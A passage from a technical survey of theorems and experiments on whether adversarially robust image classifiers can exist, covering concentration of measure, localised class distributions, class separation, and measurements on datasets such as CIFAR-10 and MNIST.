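| 1,000 | 0% | 23.5% | 23.5 points |
| 1,310 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

If a classifier labels the whole class correctly, U must be at least 1,000, and the bound is vacuous once U exceeds about 1,307. The theorem therefore constrains an accurate classifier only in the narrow range between these values, when the class fills its region of the cube almost evenly.

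### Concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem that starts from the classifier's error rate. The data lie on two spheres with the same centre and radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point came from. It can do this perfectly by comparing the point's distance from the centre with a threshold such as 1.15.

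If a classifier mislabels a given share of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single round cap. Even then, in high dimensions, the cap has to reach almost to the equator to have any appreciable area. For a classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance is at most about Φ^−1(p)/√n, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, that is about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to about 0.21. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25 apart.

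Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from these spheres, with n = 500. It made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet PGD, with each step projected back onto the sphere, found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of only 0.18. They also trained 60 networks using three designs and five training set sizes. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum.

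The theorem does not limit a classifier that makes no errors, and one of their networks made none after training on unlimited data. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, and this training made all 500 axes the right length. When the network was trained on a million points instead, 325 of the 500 coefficients that set these lengths were wrong. Its estimated error rate was still only about 10^−20, because the wrong coefficients cancel out on a typical point. An attacker can find errors by choosing a direction in which they do not cancel out.

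PGD training made the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues far more robust, even though it raised their error rate on clean images. Networks with standard training must therefore be well short of any limit on robustness that depends only on error rate, because a network near such a limit could become more robust only by reducing its error rate.

Gilmer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for MNIST by constructing a set of hypothetical errors. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the data vary most, and placed the errors at the far end of one of them. The set contained 1% of the digits, and the average l_2 distance to it was 6.59. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Errors can be far from most digits because MNIST, unlike a sphere, is stretched along a few directions. The error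 rate alone therefore cannot explain why the real network is so easy to attack.

### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a generator g turns a random Gaussian vector z with d entries, called the latent vector, into an image g(z). The generator is smooth, meaning that a small change in z causes only a small change in the image. In the simplest case, the distance between two images is at most a constant L times the distance between their latent vectors.

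Any classifier of the images also divides up the latent space, where the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies. If no class has more than half the probability, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2) × exp(−(η/L)²/2)

At η = 2L this is 83%. If we rescale images to be as long, on average, as their latent vectors, a typical image has length about √d. With L = 1, a change of 2L is then 20% of that length for d = 100, and 2% for d = 10,000.

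This theorem uses the prediction-change definition, so it applies even to a classifier that makes no errors. The changed image can even be one that the generator would produce. The theorem also applies when the classifier is a person, so Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small changes can fool human vision, or no smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space can model natural images.

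The theorem's limit on robustness for CIFAR-10 is far above what networks achieve, so it leaves room for improvement. Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with d = 100 on these images and estimated its smoothness. The bound then implies that, for at least a quarter of the images, a perturbation of at most 10% of the typical image length must change the label. In attacks that were free to leave the generator's range, perturbations within 0.02% of that length changed the label of a quarter of the images for a standard wide residual network, compared with 0.2% for one with PGD training. Adversarial training therefore increased the distance by a factor of 10, and the theorem would allow a further factor of 50.

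Restricting the attacker to generated images does not change the limit much. One can modify any classifier so that it first replaces each input with the nearest generated image. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if the original classifier withstands changes up to a certain size from one generated image to another, the modified one withstands arbitrary changes up to at least half that size.

### General theorems about concentration

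*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) removed the need to assume a particular shape. Its theorem uses only the concentration function α(b), the largest share of the probability that can lie further than b from a set holding at least half of it. A space is concentrated if α falls quickly as b grows.

Suppose a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁). Then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. If they did not, the inputs farther than b₁ from every error would hold at least half the probability, so all but at most α(b₁) of the space would lie within b₁ of them. Because the error region is larger than α(b₁), some error would then lie within b₁ of one of these inputs, which is a contradiction. Since the inputs within b₁ of an error hold more than half the probability, the definition of α implies that all but at most α(b₂)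 of inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

This argument works for any normal Lévy family, a sequence of spaces in which α(b) is at most k₁ × exp(−k₂b²n) for constants k₁ and k₂. Spheres, cubes and Gaussian distributions qualify once distances are scaled so that typical points are about 1 apart. Any product distribution, in which the n entries of an input are independent, also qualifies if distance is the share of entries that differ. If each input is 10,000 independent bits and a classifier has a 1% error rate, changing up to 304 bits per input is enough to turn at least 99% of inputs into errors.

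Mahloujifar and colleagues use the error-region definition, so their result does not apply to a perfect classifier. An appendix adapts the argument to prediction changes, and that version does not require the classifier to make errors.

*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) also proves a general result, the "strong no free lunch" theorem. The theorem assumes that the distribution of a class satisfies Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. Under this inequality, the class distribution can be turned into any other distribution by moving probability a root-mean-square distance of at most σ × √(2K), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For a Gaussian class, σ is the standard deviation in its widest direction.

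Let e be the classifier's error rate on the class, and let ε₀ = σ × √(2 log(1/e)). For any budget ε of at least ε₀, robust accuracy on the class is at most

exp(−(ε − ε₀)²/(2σ²))

If e is 1%, then ε₀ is about 3σ, and robust accuracy is at most 1% at twice that budget. Typical points in a Gaussian class with 3,072 equally variable dimensions are about 55σ from its centre, so a change of 6σ is comparatively small. Dohmatob recovers the concentric-sphere bound by setting σ to the radius divided by √(n − 1), and also treats the cube and smooth generators as special cases. The result requires the classifier to make some errors, because ε₀ becomes infinite as e goes to zero.

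Dohmatob also states a corollary in which the l_infinity threshold is √n times smaller than the l_2 threshold, but it fails for a Gaussian class with σ = 1 in every direction and a classifier that errs only when the first coordinate is above 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. Moving a typical input into the error region requires changing that coordinate by about 2.33, regardless of n and in either norm. The single-pixel classifier on the cube presents the same obstacle.

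In Dohmatob's experiments, the accuracy of a small MNIST network fell slowly as the l_infinity budget grew, then collapsed past a certain point, as his theorem would predict. But accuracy would collapse the same way for any network whose decision boundary is about equally far from all the images, whether or not the data are concentrated.

### Which theorems need a classifier with errors?

| Theorem | Assumption about the data | What counts as an adversarial example | Covers a perfect classifier? |
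|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Density on the sphere or cube has a moderate peak | A label other than the original's true class | Yes |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator turns Gaussian vectors into images | A change of prediction | Yes |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Points spread evenly over a sphere | A real error on the same sphere | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | A real error | No, except in the prediction-change version |
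| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies the transportation-cost inequality | A label other than the original's true class, at a point the class can produce | No |

The exemption for perfect classifiers is narrow. On a high-dimensional sphere, even an error rate of one in a million leaves errors close to most points, so a robust classifier would have to be almost perfect. Two of the theorems do cover a perfect classifier, but in that case the small change alters the true class, so the classifier is right to change its answer.

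*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends these arguments by applying isoperimetry to convolutional networks with random weights. But none of the theorems derives its assumptions from photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere bound likely does not by itself explain adversarial examples in practice.

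### Premises that real data could violate

- Each class is spread out. Shafahi and colleagues need a moderate peak density, and a localised distribution, which puts nearly all its probability in a region of exponentially small volume, does not have one. They suggest that adding a little noise to every image would give even a very thin class some volume. But noise of up to 8/255 around a single CIFAR-10 image has a density about 10^3694 times the uniform density. The class would need about 10^3693 well-separated images to bring the peak down to 7.
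- The data vary about equally in a great many directions. In Dohmatob's theorem, the widest direction sets σ. If a class is wide in a few directions and narrow in all the others, ε₀ may be as large as the typical distance between two of its images.
- The entries of an input are independent. The result for product distributions depends on this, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values.
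- One smooth function generates every class. If there are gaps between the classes, the generator has to jump from one to another. Fawzi and colleagues note that a separate generating function for each class would count as non-smooth, and their bound then loses its force.
- Some errors are unavoidable. If the classes do not overlap, a classifier with no errors can exist, and the theorems that start from an error rate do not limit its robustness.

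## What must the data be like for a robust classifier to exist?

The impossibility theorems do not rule out a robust classifier when a class puts nearly all its probability in a tiny part of the input space. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be concentrated in this way. They also proved that a robust classifier always exists if the classes are both concentrated and far enough apart. Because people recognise photographs robustly, they inferred that natural images are probably concentrated too, and that the impossibility theorems therefore do not rule out a robust classifier for them.

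### Localised distributions

A distribution q over inputs with n values is localised if some region S meets two conditions:

- q(S) ≥ 1 − δ, so S holds all but a share δ of the probability.
- Vol(S) ≤ C exp(−nε), so the volume of S is exponentially small in n.

Here C is a constant, and in the theorems ε is also the attack budget.

Pal and colleagues originally called such a distribution "concentrated", a term easily confused with concentration of measure, which has the opposite consequence. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) uses "highly concentrated" for data on which adversarial examples are unavoidable, whereas a robust classifier can exist only on data that are concentrated in Pal and colleagues' sense. Pal, Vidal and Sulam therefore switched to "localized" in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024), as did Malekzadeh Goradel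 and colleagues.

The 2024 paper uses a simple family of distributions to show that localisation and concentration of measure are different. Each of the n values is uniform between 0 and a, so the data fill a smaller cube of volume a^n. For a = 0.5 and n = 3,072, that is 2^−3072 of the full cube. The distribution becomes more localised as a shrinks, but its concentration of measure stays the same if distance is the number of values that differ between two points, because shrinking the cube does not change that number.

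The definition is informative only when C is comparable to the volume of the whole input space or smaller. In 3,072 dimensions, for example, a ball of radius 1 has a volume of only about e^−7980, so every distribution inside it meets the definition with C = 1, δ = 0 and ε = 2.5, however spread out it is within the ball.

### A robust classifier implies a localised class

Pal and colleagues assume that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and that the data stay at least ε away from its surface, so that an attack with an l_2 budget of ε never leaves the ball. Suppose a classifier f has a robust error of at most δ, meaning that at most a share δ of inputs are misclassified or vulnerable. The proof then takes four steps:

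1. The robust error is an average over the classes, so at least one class k has a robust error of at most δ on its own inputs.
2. Let A be the region that f labels k, and let A⁻ be the part of A that lies at least ε inside its boundary. An input of class k is safe only if its whole ball lies in A, which means that the input lies in A⁻. So A⁻ holds at least 1 − δ of the class's probability.
3. Surrounding every point of A⁻ with a ball of radius ε gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a minimum volume for such an enlarged set: Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(A⁻)^(1/n) + ε Vol(B)^(1/n), where B is the ball of radius 1.
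4. A lies inside B, so Vol(B) is at least Vol(A). Substituting this gives Vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − ε)^n Vol(A), which is at most exp(−nε) Vol(A).

The class is therefore localised on A⁻, with C equal to the volume of A. This is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies just beneath its surface. For example, reducing the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% leaves only e^−31 of its volume.

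If the K classes are equally common, each has a robust error of at most Kδ, so every class is localised with Kδ in place of δ. With ten classes, this guarantees nothing once δ reaches 10%, and the best CIFAR-10 networks still fail on about a quarter of test images under perturbations of size 8/255.

### A gap between the classes is enough

Localisation does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore define strong localisation, which requires each class k to have a region S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of the class's probability. It also requires that at most γ of the class's probability lies within 2ε of any other class's region. They prove that, under these conditions, there is a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ.

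The classifier predicts k at every point that is within ε of S_k and farther than ε from all the other regions. Elsewhere, it may predict anything. All but δ + γ of class k lies in S_k and more than 2ε from the other regions. An attack of size ε leaves such an input within ε of S_k and more than ε from the other regions, so the classifier still predicts k.

This argument depends only on the gap, not on the volume of S_k. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) had already shown that the gap is sufficient. It proves that if every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the nearest class gives a classifier with no errors at radius r, however large the classes are.

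If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, the ε-balls around them overlap. A gap of ε is therefore not enough in general, although Pal and colleagues suggest that a different proof might need only that.

For two equally common classes, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, found the exact condition by counting such collisions. They pair inputs from one class with inputs from the other whose balls overlap, covering as much of the probability as possible. They prove that if these pairs cover a share m of each class, the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve is m/2. If 30% of cats can be paired with dogs, for example, that minimum is 15%. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, also express the lowest possible error as a transport cost between the two classes.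 The condition depends on how much of the classes can collide, not on volume.

All these results use one radius for the whole data set, which may not suit the data. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, give an example with two pairs of oppositely labelled points, one pair 0.2 apart and the other 1.1 apart. The close pair limits the radius to 0.1, and a classifier can be perfect at that radius yet protect the distant pair far less than it could. They also prove that for some well-separated data, raising the radius slightly too far makes the best robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs. They propose a radius that varies from point to point, for instance half the distance to the nearest example with a different label.

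### An example on the sphere

Pal and colleagues show how a robust classifier can exist for localised data despite the impossibility theorems, using a problem on the unit sphere, where Shafahi and colleagues had proved their bound. They choose a pole P and measure distance along the surface. In class 1, the distance from P is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.1. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common.

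Points at a distance θ from P form a smaller sphere whose area is proportional to sin^(n−2) θ, which is nearly zero close to P. To make every distance equally likely, the density of class 1 has to be proportional to 1/sin^(n−2) θ, which grows without limit near P. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues subtracts a term proportional to the peak density, so it guarantees nothing for class 1.

A flat cut through the sphere separates the classes. The classifier predicts class 1 for points within 0.1 of P, which are those with x·P ≥ cos(0.1), and class 2 for all others. It makes no errors on unaltered inputs. An attacker with budget ε can fool it on class 1 inputs that lie within ε of the cut, which are a share ε/0.1 of the class. The table compares this with the least that the theorem would allow for a class spread evenly over a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, if the classifier gave that class no more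 than half of the surface:

| Budget ε | Class 1 inputs that an attack can flip | Evenly spread class, wrong or vulnerable, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 46% |
| 0.03 | 30% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 98.7% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.9999% |

The classifier beats the bound at small budgets, but it is hardly robust at 0.05 and useless for class 1 at 0.1. The classes touch at the cut, and localisation cannot make up for the lack of a gap between them. Pal and colleagues get a better result by moving class 2 to the opposite hemisphere, with distances from the opposite pole spread evenly up to π/2, and cutting at the equator. An attack with a budget of 0.1 can then move only 6.4% of class 2 across the cut.

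Class 2 in the original example fills almost the entire sphere, so it is not localised relative to the sphere. Attacks still almost never succeed against it, because even at ε = 0.1 the vulnerable ring around the cut covers less than 10^−2000 of the surface. The result that every class must be localised when classes are equally common does not hold on the sphere, which has no edge that the data must lie away from.

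### Does robustness show that natural images are special?

Pal and colleagues write that their theorem suggests MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet might be localised. In their conference slides for *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, they more boldly call the impossibility results "vacuous for natural data-distributions". It does follow that some class is localised if a robust classifier exists and the assumptions hold, but this conclusion is much weaker than it sounds.

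How localised the data must be depends on the classifier, through ε, δ and the volume of A. Pal and colleagues give the example of data with 95% dogs and 5% cats. A classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust error of 5% at any budget, even if the dogs are spread over all the space available to them. A is then the whole ball, and the theorem confines the dogs only to a share (1 − ε)^n of it. The assumption that data stay ε away from the surface already confines them to a ball of that volume, so the theorem adds no further restriction in this case.

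For other classifiers it may add very little. The same proof works in the cube of possible images with an l_infinity budget of 8/255, if every pixel value stays at least 8/255 away from 0 and 1. For CIFAR-sized images, the volume of A⁻ is then at most (1 − 16/255)^3072, or about e^−199, times the volume of A. But the images that satisfy the assumption fill only about e^−199 of the cube. If the classifier gives the class a tenth of the cube, the proof improves this bound only to about e^−201 of the cube. Many real images also violate the assumption. MNIST digits, for example, consist mostly of pure black and white pixels.

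Even coloured static can occupy a volume of only e^−199. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 values is drawn at random between 8/255 and 247/255, and the image is labelled by whether its first value is above 0.5. The two classes are equally common, and a classifier that uses only the first value has a robust accuracy of 93.3% at 8/255, far above that of any CIFAR-10 network. These data are localised, as the theorem requires, but have no structure. The effect is even larger when the input space is a ball, as in the original theorem, because the whole cube fills only about e^−2225 of the smallest ball that contains it.

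Pal and colleagues argue that small volume is implicit in the transport results, because concentration of measure would make spread-out classes easy to pair. That is true for large budgets, but at 8/255 only 13.4% of the static in each class can be paired with the other class, even though the images are spread over the whole region the margins allow.

The gap between classes is the more informative condition. Pal and colleagues argue from perception that a small change to a picture of a dog does not produce a cat, so clear pictures of dogs should lie some distance from clear pictures of cats. This is plausible for small perturbation budgets. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues caution that checking strong localisation for real images is generally intractable. They also found that attacks became easier at higher resolutions even though the classes were localised.

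### Existence and training

Pal and colleagues stress that their results concern only whether a robust classifier exists. The classifier in their proof requires the regions S_k, which nobody can write down for photographs, and the researchers expect these regions to be so complicated that finding a robust classifier may be computationally hard. The theorems also do not involve adversarial training. They would hold even if PGD training had never produced a robust network, so they cannot show that its success comes from the geometry of the data.

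Even when data are simple and well separated, training may not find a robust network that exists, or robustness may require a very large network. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) shows that, for data in distant clusters, standard training by gradient descent with infinitely small steps leads to a network that small perturbations can fool, although robust networks for the same data exist. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, showed that the same kind of training finds a robust network on such data if a polynomial variant replaces the ReLU. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) constructs classes that a flat boundary separates with a clear gap, but for which high robust accuracy on test data requires a network of exponential size.

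### A classifier built from subspaces

Pal and colleagues built a classifier that directly uses the geometry of one type of localised data. They assume that each class lies near a low-dimensional linear subspace, a flat sheet through the origin. In a simple example, class 1 fills a thin slab of a cube where the first coordinate is nearly 0, and class 2 fills another where the second coordinate is nearly 0. The slabs cross, but only a small part of each lies near the crossing. For slabs of thickness t, some classifier has a robust error of at most t/2 + 2ε.

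For real data, the classifier describes a new image x as a combination of a few training images:

1. Find weights for the training images whose weighted sum is close to x, while keeping the sum of the absolute weights small. This penalty sets most of the weights to zero.
2. Solve the equivalent dual problem. Multiply x by a constant λ and find the nearest point d in a many-sided solid, the set of points whose inner product with every training image lies between −1 and 1. Each training image contributes two opposite faces.
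3. List the training images whose faces d touches. Only these images can have nonzero weights in step 1.
4. Predict the most common label on the list.

If an attack changes x but the nearest point stays on the same face, the list and the prediction stay the same. The certificate for x is the set of all such changes. This set is a polyhedron that extends without limit in some directions, so some perturbations with a very large l_2 norm are harmless. In other directions, a short perturbation may be enough to leave the polyhedron.

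Pal and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 10,000 training digits, each scaled to length 1, and the subspace classifier was about 97% accurate. They compared it with randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and takes a majority vote over a network's answers. The smoothed network's certified accuracy fell below chance at an l_2 budget of about 0.06. They then attacked the smoothed network with PGD, restricting the perturbations to the subspace classifier's polyhedra, within which that classifier's predictions provably cannot change. The smoothed network's accuracy under this attack was below chance by a budget of about 0.4.

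The comparison is one-sided because the attacker was restricted to a region where the subspace classifier cannot be fooled. It shows that the classifier's certificates cover perturbations that smoothing misses, which was the stated aim, but not that the classifier is more robust in an ordinary l_2 ball. Its exact l_2 radius takes too much computation to find in practice, and a black-box attack did find perturbations that fool it. The smoothing certificates also used only 100 noise samples per image, which limits the radius they can prove to about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. On CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues applied the method to features from pretrained networks instead of pixels, and left open whether small changes to the pixels could disrupt those features.

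### Extensions to sparse attacks and Gaussian features

The 2024 paper extends both theorems to an attacker who may change up to k of the n values by any amount. The sufficient condition holds for any measure of distance. The necessary condition no longer needs a margin at the edge of the cube, and the volume of the safe region is at most exp(−k²/n)/(1 − Vol(A)). For a constant classifier, Vol(A) is 1 and the bound is infinite, so this version correctly places no condition on the data.

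Pal and colleagues apply this theorem to ImageNet, arguing that the dataset must be localised because people can still recognise a photograph after a few pixels change, though they add that the parameters are unknown. The bound is weak for such small changes. Changing ten colour pixels in a 224 × 224 image alters 30 of its 150,528 values, and the bound, exp(−k²/n), is then 0.994, so a class could still fill nearly the whole cube. The bound becomes strong only for much larger changes, falling to e^−166 with 5,000 altered values, about 3% of the image.

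They also built a classifier, Box-NN, that covers each class with boxes and gives an image the class of the box it can be moved into by changing the fewest values. On MNIST, it withstands any change to 13 pixels for half of the test images, compared with 12 for the best earlier method. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, the figures are 22 and 16. Good boxes are harder to learn for more complicated images.

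In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) criticise the original theory for leaving the regions S_k implicit and for having parameters that are hard to estimate. They assume instead that each class is Gaussian, which makes the regions ellipsoids and turns the conditions for localisation and separation into formulas in the means and covariances. Photographs are not Gaussian in pixel space, so a pretrained network first converts them into approximately Gaussian features. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true features and the fitted Gaussians is κ, certified accuracy drops by at most √(κ/2).

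On CIFAR-10, their classifier has 90.1% clean accuracy and 78.2% certified accuracy at an l_2 budget of 0.5, where the best earlier method in their table certifies 60.2%. On ImageNet at a budget of 1, its certified accuracy is 45.7%, well below the 67.0% of a much slower method based on diffusion models. The certificates depend on how strongly the network can amplify a small change in the image. Emmanouilidis and colleagues only estimate this, and too low an estimate would make a certificate wrong. Their feature network is a version of the image model CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarial examples. The favourable geometry therefore belongs to features that adversarial training helped to shape, and may not be present in the images themselves.

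## Do real image classes have that geometry?

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so researchers have to infer its geometry from samples. They have estimated how much volume a class fills, how far apart the classes lie, and how few images could lie close to a classifier's errors. Some of these estimates are more trustworthy than others, because some need only a few thousand images while others would need far more than anyone could collect.

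### The volume of a class

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether image classes are localised, meaning that nearly all of a class lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of values n. They used three collections. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one. They shrank the same pictures to several sizes, which changes n without changing the content.

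For each class, they fitted a box around all its images. The sides run along the images' principal components, and each side is just long enough to reach the most extreme images. If the box has volume V, the localisation rate is

λ = −ln(V)/n

The typical side (the geometric mean) is then e^−λ. The cube of all possible images has volume 1 and a rate of 0.

The average rate for VegSeed classes was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the typical side fell from about 0.45 to 0.05. The other two collections followed the same pattern. For a robust classifier at 8/255 in the l_infinity norm, the volume limit of (1 − 16/255)^n from the previous section requires a rate of only about 0.065. Images of random static would fall far short of this, because a box fitted to 30,000 of them at 32 × 32 would have sides of about 2.3, longer than the cube's, and a rate of about −0.8.

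At the measured rates, the impossibility theorem of Shafahi and colleagues is also vacuous for these classes. At λ = 0.80, its bound is above zero only when the attacker changes a typical pixel value by about half its range.

However, most of the localisation has nothing to do with classes. At 96 × 96, a box around the whole of VegSeed has a rate of 2.31, compared with 2.91 for a single class. For ResynthDB the rates are 2.46 and 2.70. Neighbouring pixels in any sharp picture are nearly equal, so the set of all such pictures is extremely thin in most directions. This smoothness is the main reason the average VegSeed box at 96 × 96 has less volume than one l_infinity ball of radius 8/255, whose sides are 0.063 long.

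### Could the method inflate the rate?

The box has zero volume unless a class has more than n images, and VegSeed has only 300 per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device and do not claim it reproduces the true distribution.

One source of bias is easy to calculate. When a sample has barely more images than dimensions, some directions look narrower than they are, and the fitted axes pick them out. For independent images from a Gaussian distribution, random-matrix theory gives an excess in λ of about

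½ × [1 + ((1 − c)/c) × ln(1 − c)]

where c is n divided by the number of images. The last column below gives this excess for 30,000 images.

| Resolution | n | Images per dimension | VegSeed λ | Food-30 λ | ResynthDB λ | Expected excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 9.8 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 0.03 |
| 48 × 48 | 6,912 | 4.3 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 0.06 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 2.4 | 1.82 | 1.53 | 2.02 | 0.12 |
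| 96 × 96 | 27,648 | 1.1 | 2.91 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 0.39 |

This effect accounts for less than a fifth of the rise for VegSeed, and about a quarter for the other two.

The augmentation is a bigger problem because 100 versions of one photograph are not 100 independent photographs. The 300 originals in a VegSeed class can vary in at most 299 directions. Without augmentation, the other 99% of the box's sides at 96 × 96 would have zero length, so their lengths depend on how far the chosen filters and rotations move a picture. If the axes were fixed, new photographs could only lengthen the sides, which would lower the rate. Augmentation can also make the sides too long by adding variation that real photographs lack.

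For the rate to fall to 0.065, the typical VegSeed side would have to double at 32 × 32 and grow 17-fold at 96 × 96, so it is fairly safe to say that these classes are localised. The exact rates, and how fast they rise with resolution, are much less certain.

### Attacks at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks to test whether higher-resolution images are harder to attack, as they should be if localisation were enough for robustness. They combined four designs (MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a classifier on top of the pretrained CLIP image encoder) with four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. Each combination had four versions: one without a defence, one with adversarial training in the l_2 norm, and two that cleaned the input by JPEG compression or denoising. They used PGD to search for the smallest change that would make each network misclassify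 each image.

The table gives the change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The root-mean-square (RMS) change is in units of 1/255 of the pixel range.

| Data | RMS change, 64 × 64 | RMS change, 400 × 400 | l_2 length, 64 × 64 | l_2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
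| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per value fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8, from which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as resolution rises. But the perturbation's l_2 length, which the theorems bound, increased. Both can happen because the larger images have 39 times as many values. The change per value is the better guide to what a person would notice. Enlarging a successful perturbation along with its image would leave the change per value the same and multiply the l_2 length by 6.25. The l_2 length needed for the attacks on higher-resolution images grew by much less.

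Part of this may come from the attacker's extra freedom at higher resolutions. The CLIP network resizes every picture to 224 × 224, so it always receives the same number of values, but the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended version on VegSeed was still ten times smaller at the highest resolution than at the lowest. Enlarging a 64 × 64 picture turns any perturbation of it into a smooth pattern, whereas an attacker who starts from a larger picture can also use fine detail.

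The training method affected robustness more than resolution did. On Food-30 at 400 × 400, adversarial training raised the RMS change needed to fool a ResNet-50 from 0.33 steps to 1.9. The pictures were the same in both cases, and so was their geometry. Adversarial training also produced the most robust network in 11 of the 12 combinations of data set and resolution.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved that on the cube, for classes of bounded density, the extra change needed for a targeted attack rather than an untargeted one becomes negligible as n grows. Their volume estimates contradict the bounded-density assumption, but their experiments mostly agree with the prediction. For VegSeed, the mean squared change for a targeted attack was 3.8 times that for an untargeted one at 64 × 64, and 2.3 times at 400 × 400. On ResynthDB the ratio did not fall steadily. They leave open whether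 the effect of resolution comes from high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks.

They did not measure the distance between classes, although a robust classifier depends on it more directly than on volume.

### Distances between labelled images

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured these distances in the l_infinity norm for four data sets. Two of these are SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet categories into nine classes. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label.

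| Data set | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy pictures, including three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. In every row the smallest distance exceeds 2ε, so no two balls around differently labelled images overlap. This also holds for MNIST at the more common ε of 0.3, but not at 0.4. The closest CIFAR-10 pair differs by 54 on the 0–255 scale in at least one pixel value.

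With a gap like this, the rule that assigns each input to the nearest class is robust. Suppose any two points from different classes are at least 2r apart, and let d_i(x) be the distance from an input x to the nearest point of class i. The proof that the rule withstands every perturbation of size less than r is short:

1. If x belongs to class y, then d_y(x) = 0, and d_j(x) is at least 2r for every other class j.
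2. Moving x by less than r changes each of these distances by less than r, by the triangle inequality.
3. At the altered input x′, d_y(x′) is therefore less than r, while d_j(x′) is still greater than r. The classifier still chooses y.

Yang and colleagues divide the distances by r to get scores that change by at most 1/r per unit of movement. This limit on the slope near the data makes the scores locally Lipschitz. The researchers conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on these data sets.

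If the CIFAR-10 training images were the only images, the rule would withstand any change smaller than 0.106, or 27/255. That figure is suspiciously high, since changes of 25/255 can mislead people about what a CIFAR-10 picture shows. The training images are evidently farther apart than the classes people recognise.

The rule also needs every point of each class, not just a sample. With a finite training set, it becomes ordinary nearest-neighbour classification. A new cat picture is no longer at distance zero from the known cats, so the first step of the proof fails.

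Yang and colleagues did show that a neural network can represent a robust solution for a given set of images. They trained a wide residual network with access to the CIFAR-10 test set, and it reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack on those images. Lack of capacity therefore can't explain failure on that test set, but the result doesn't show whether a network can be robust on images it has never seen.

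### Random points are far apart too

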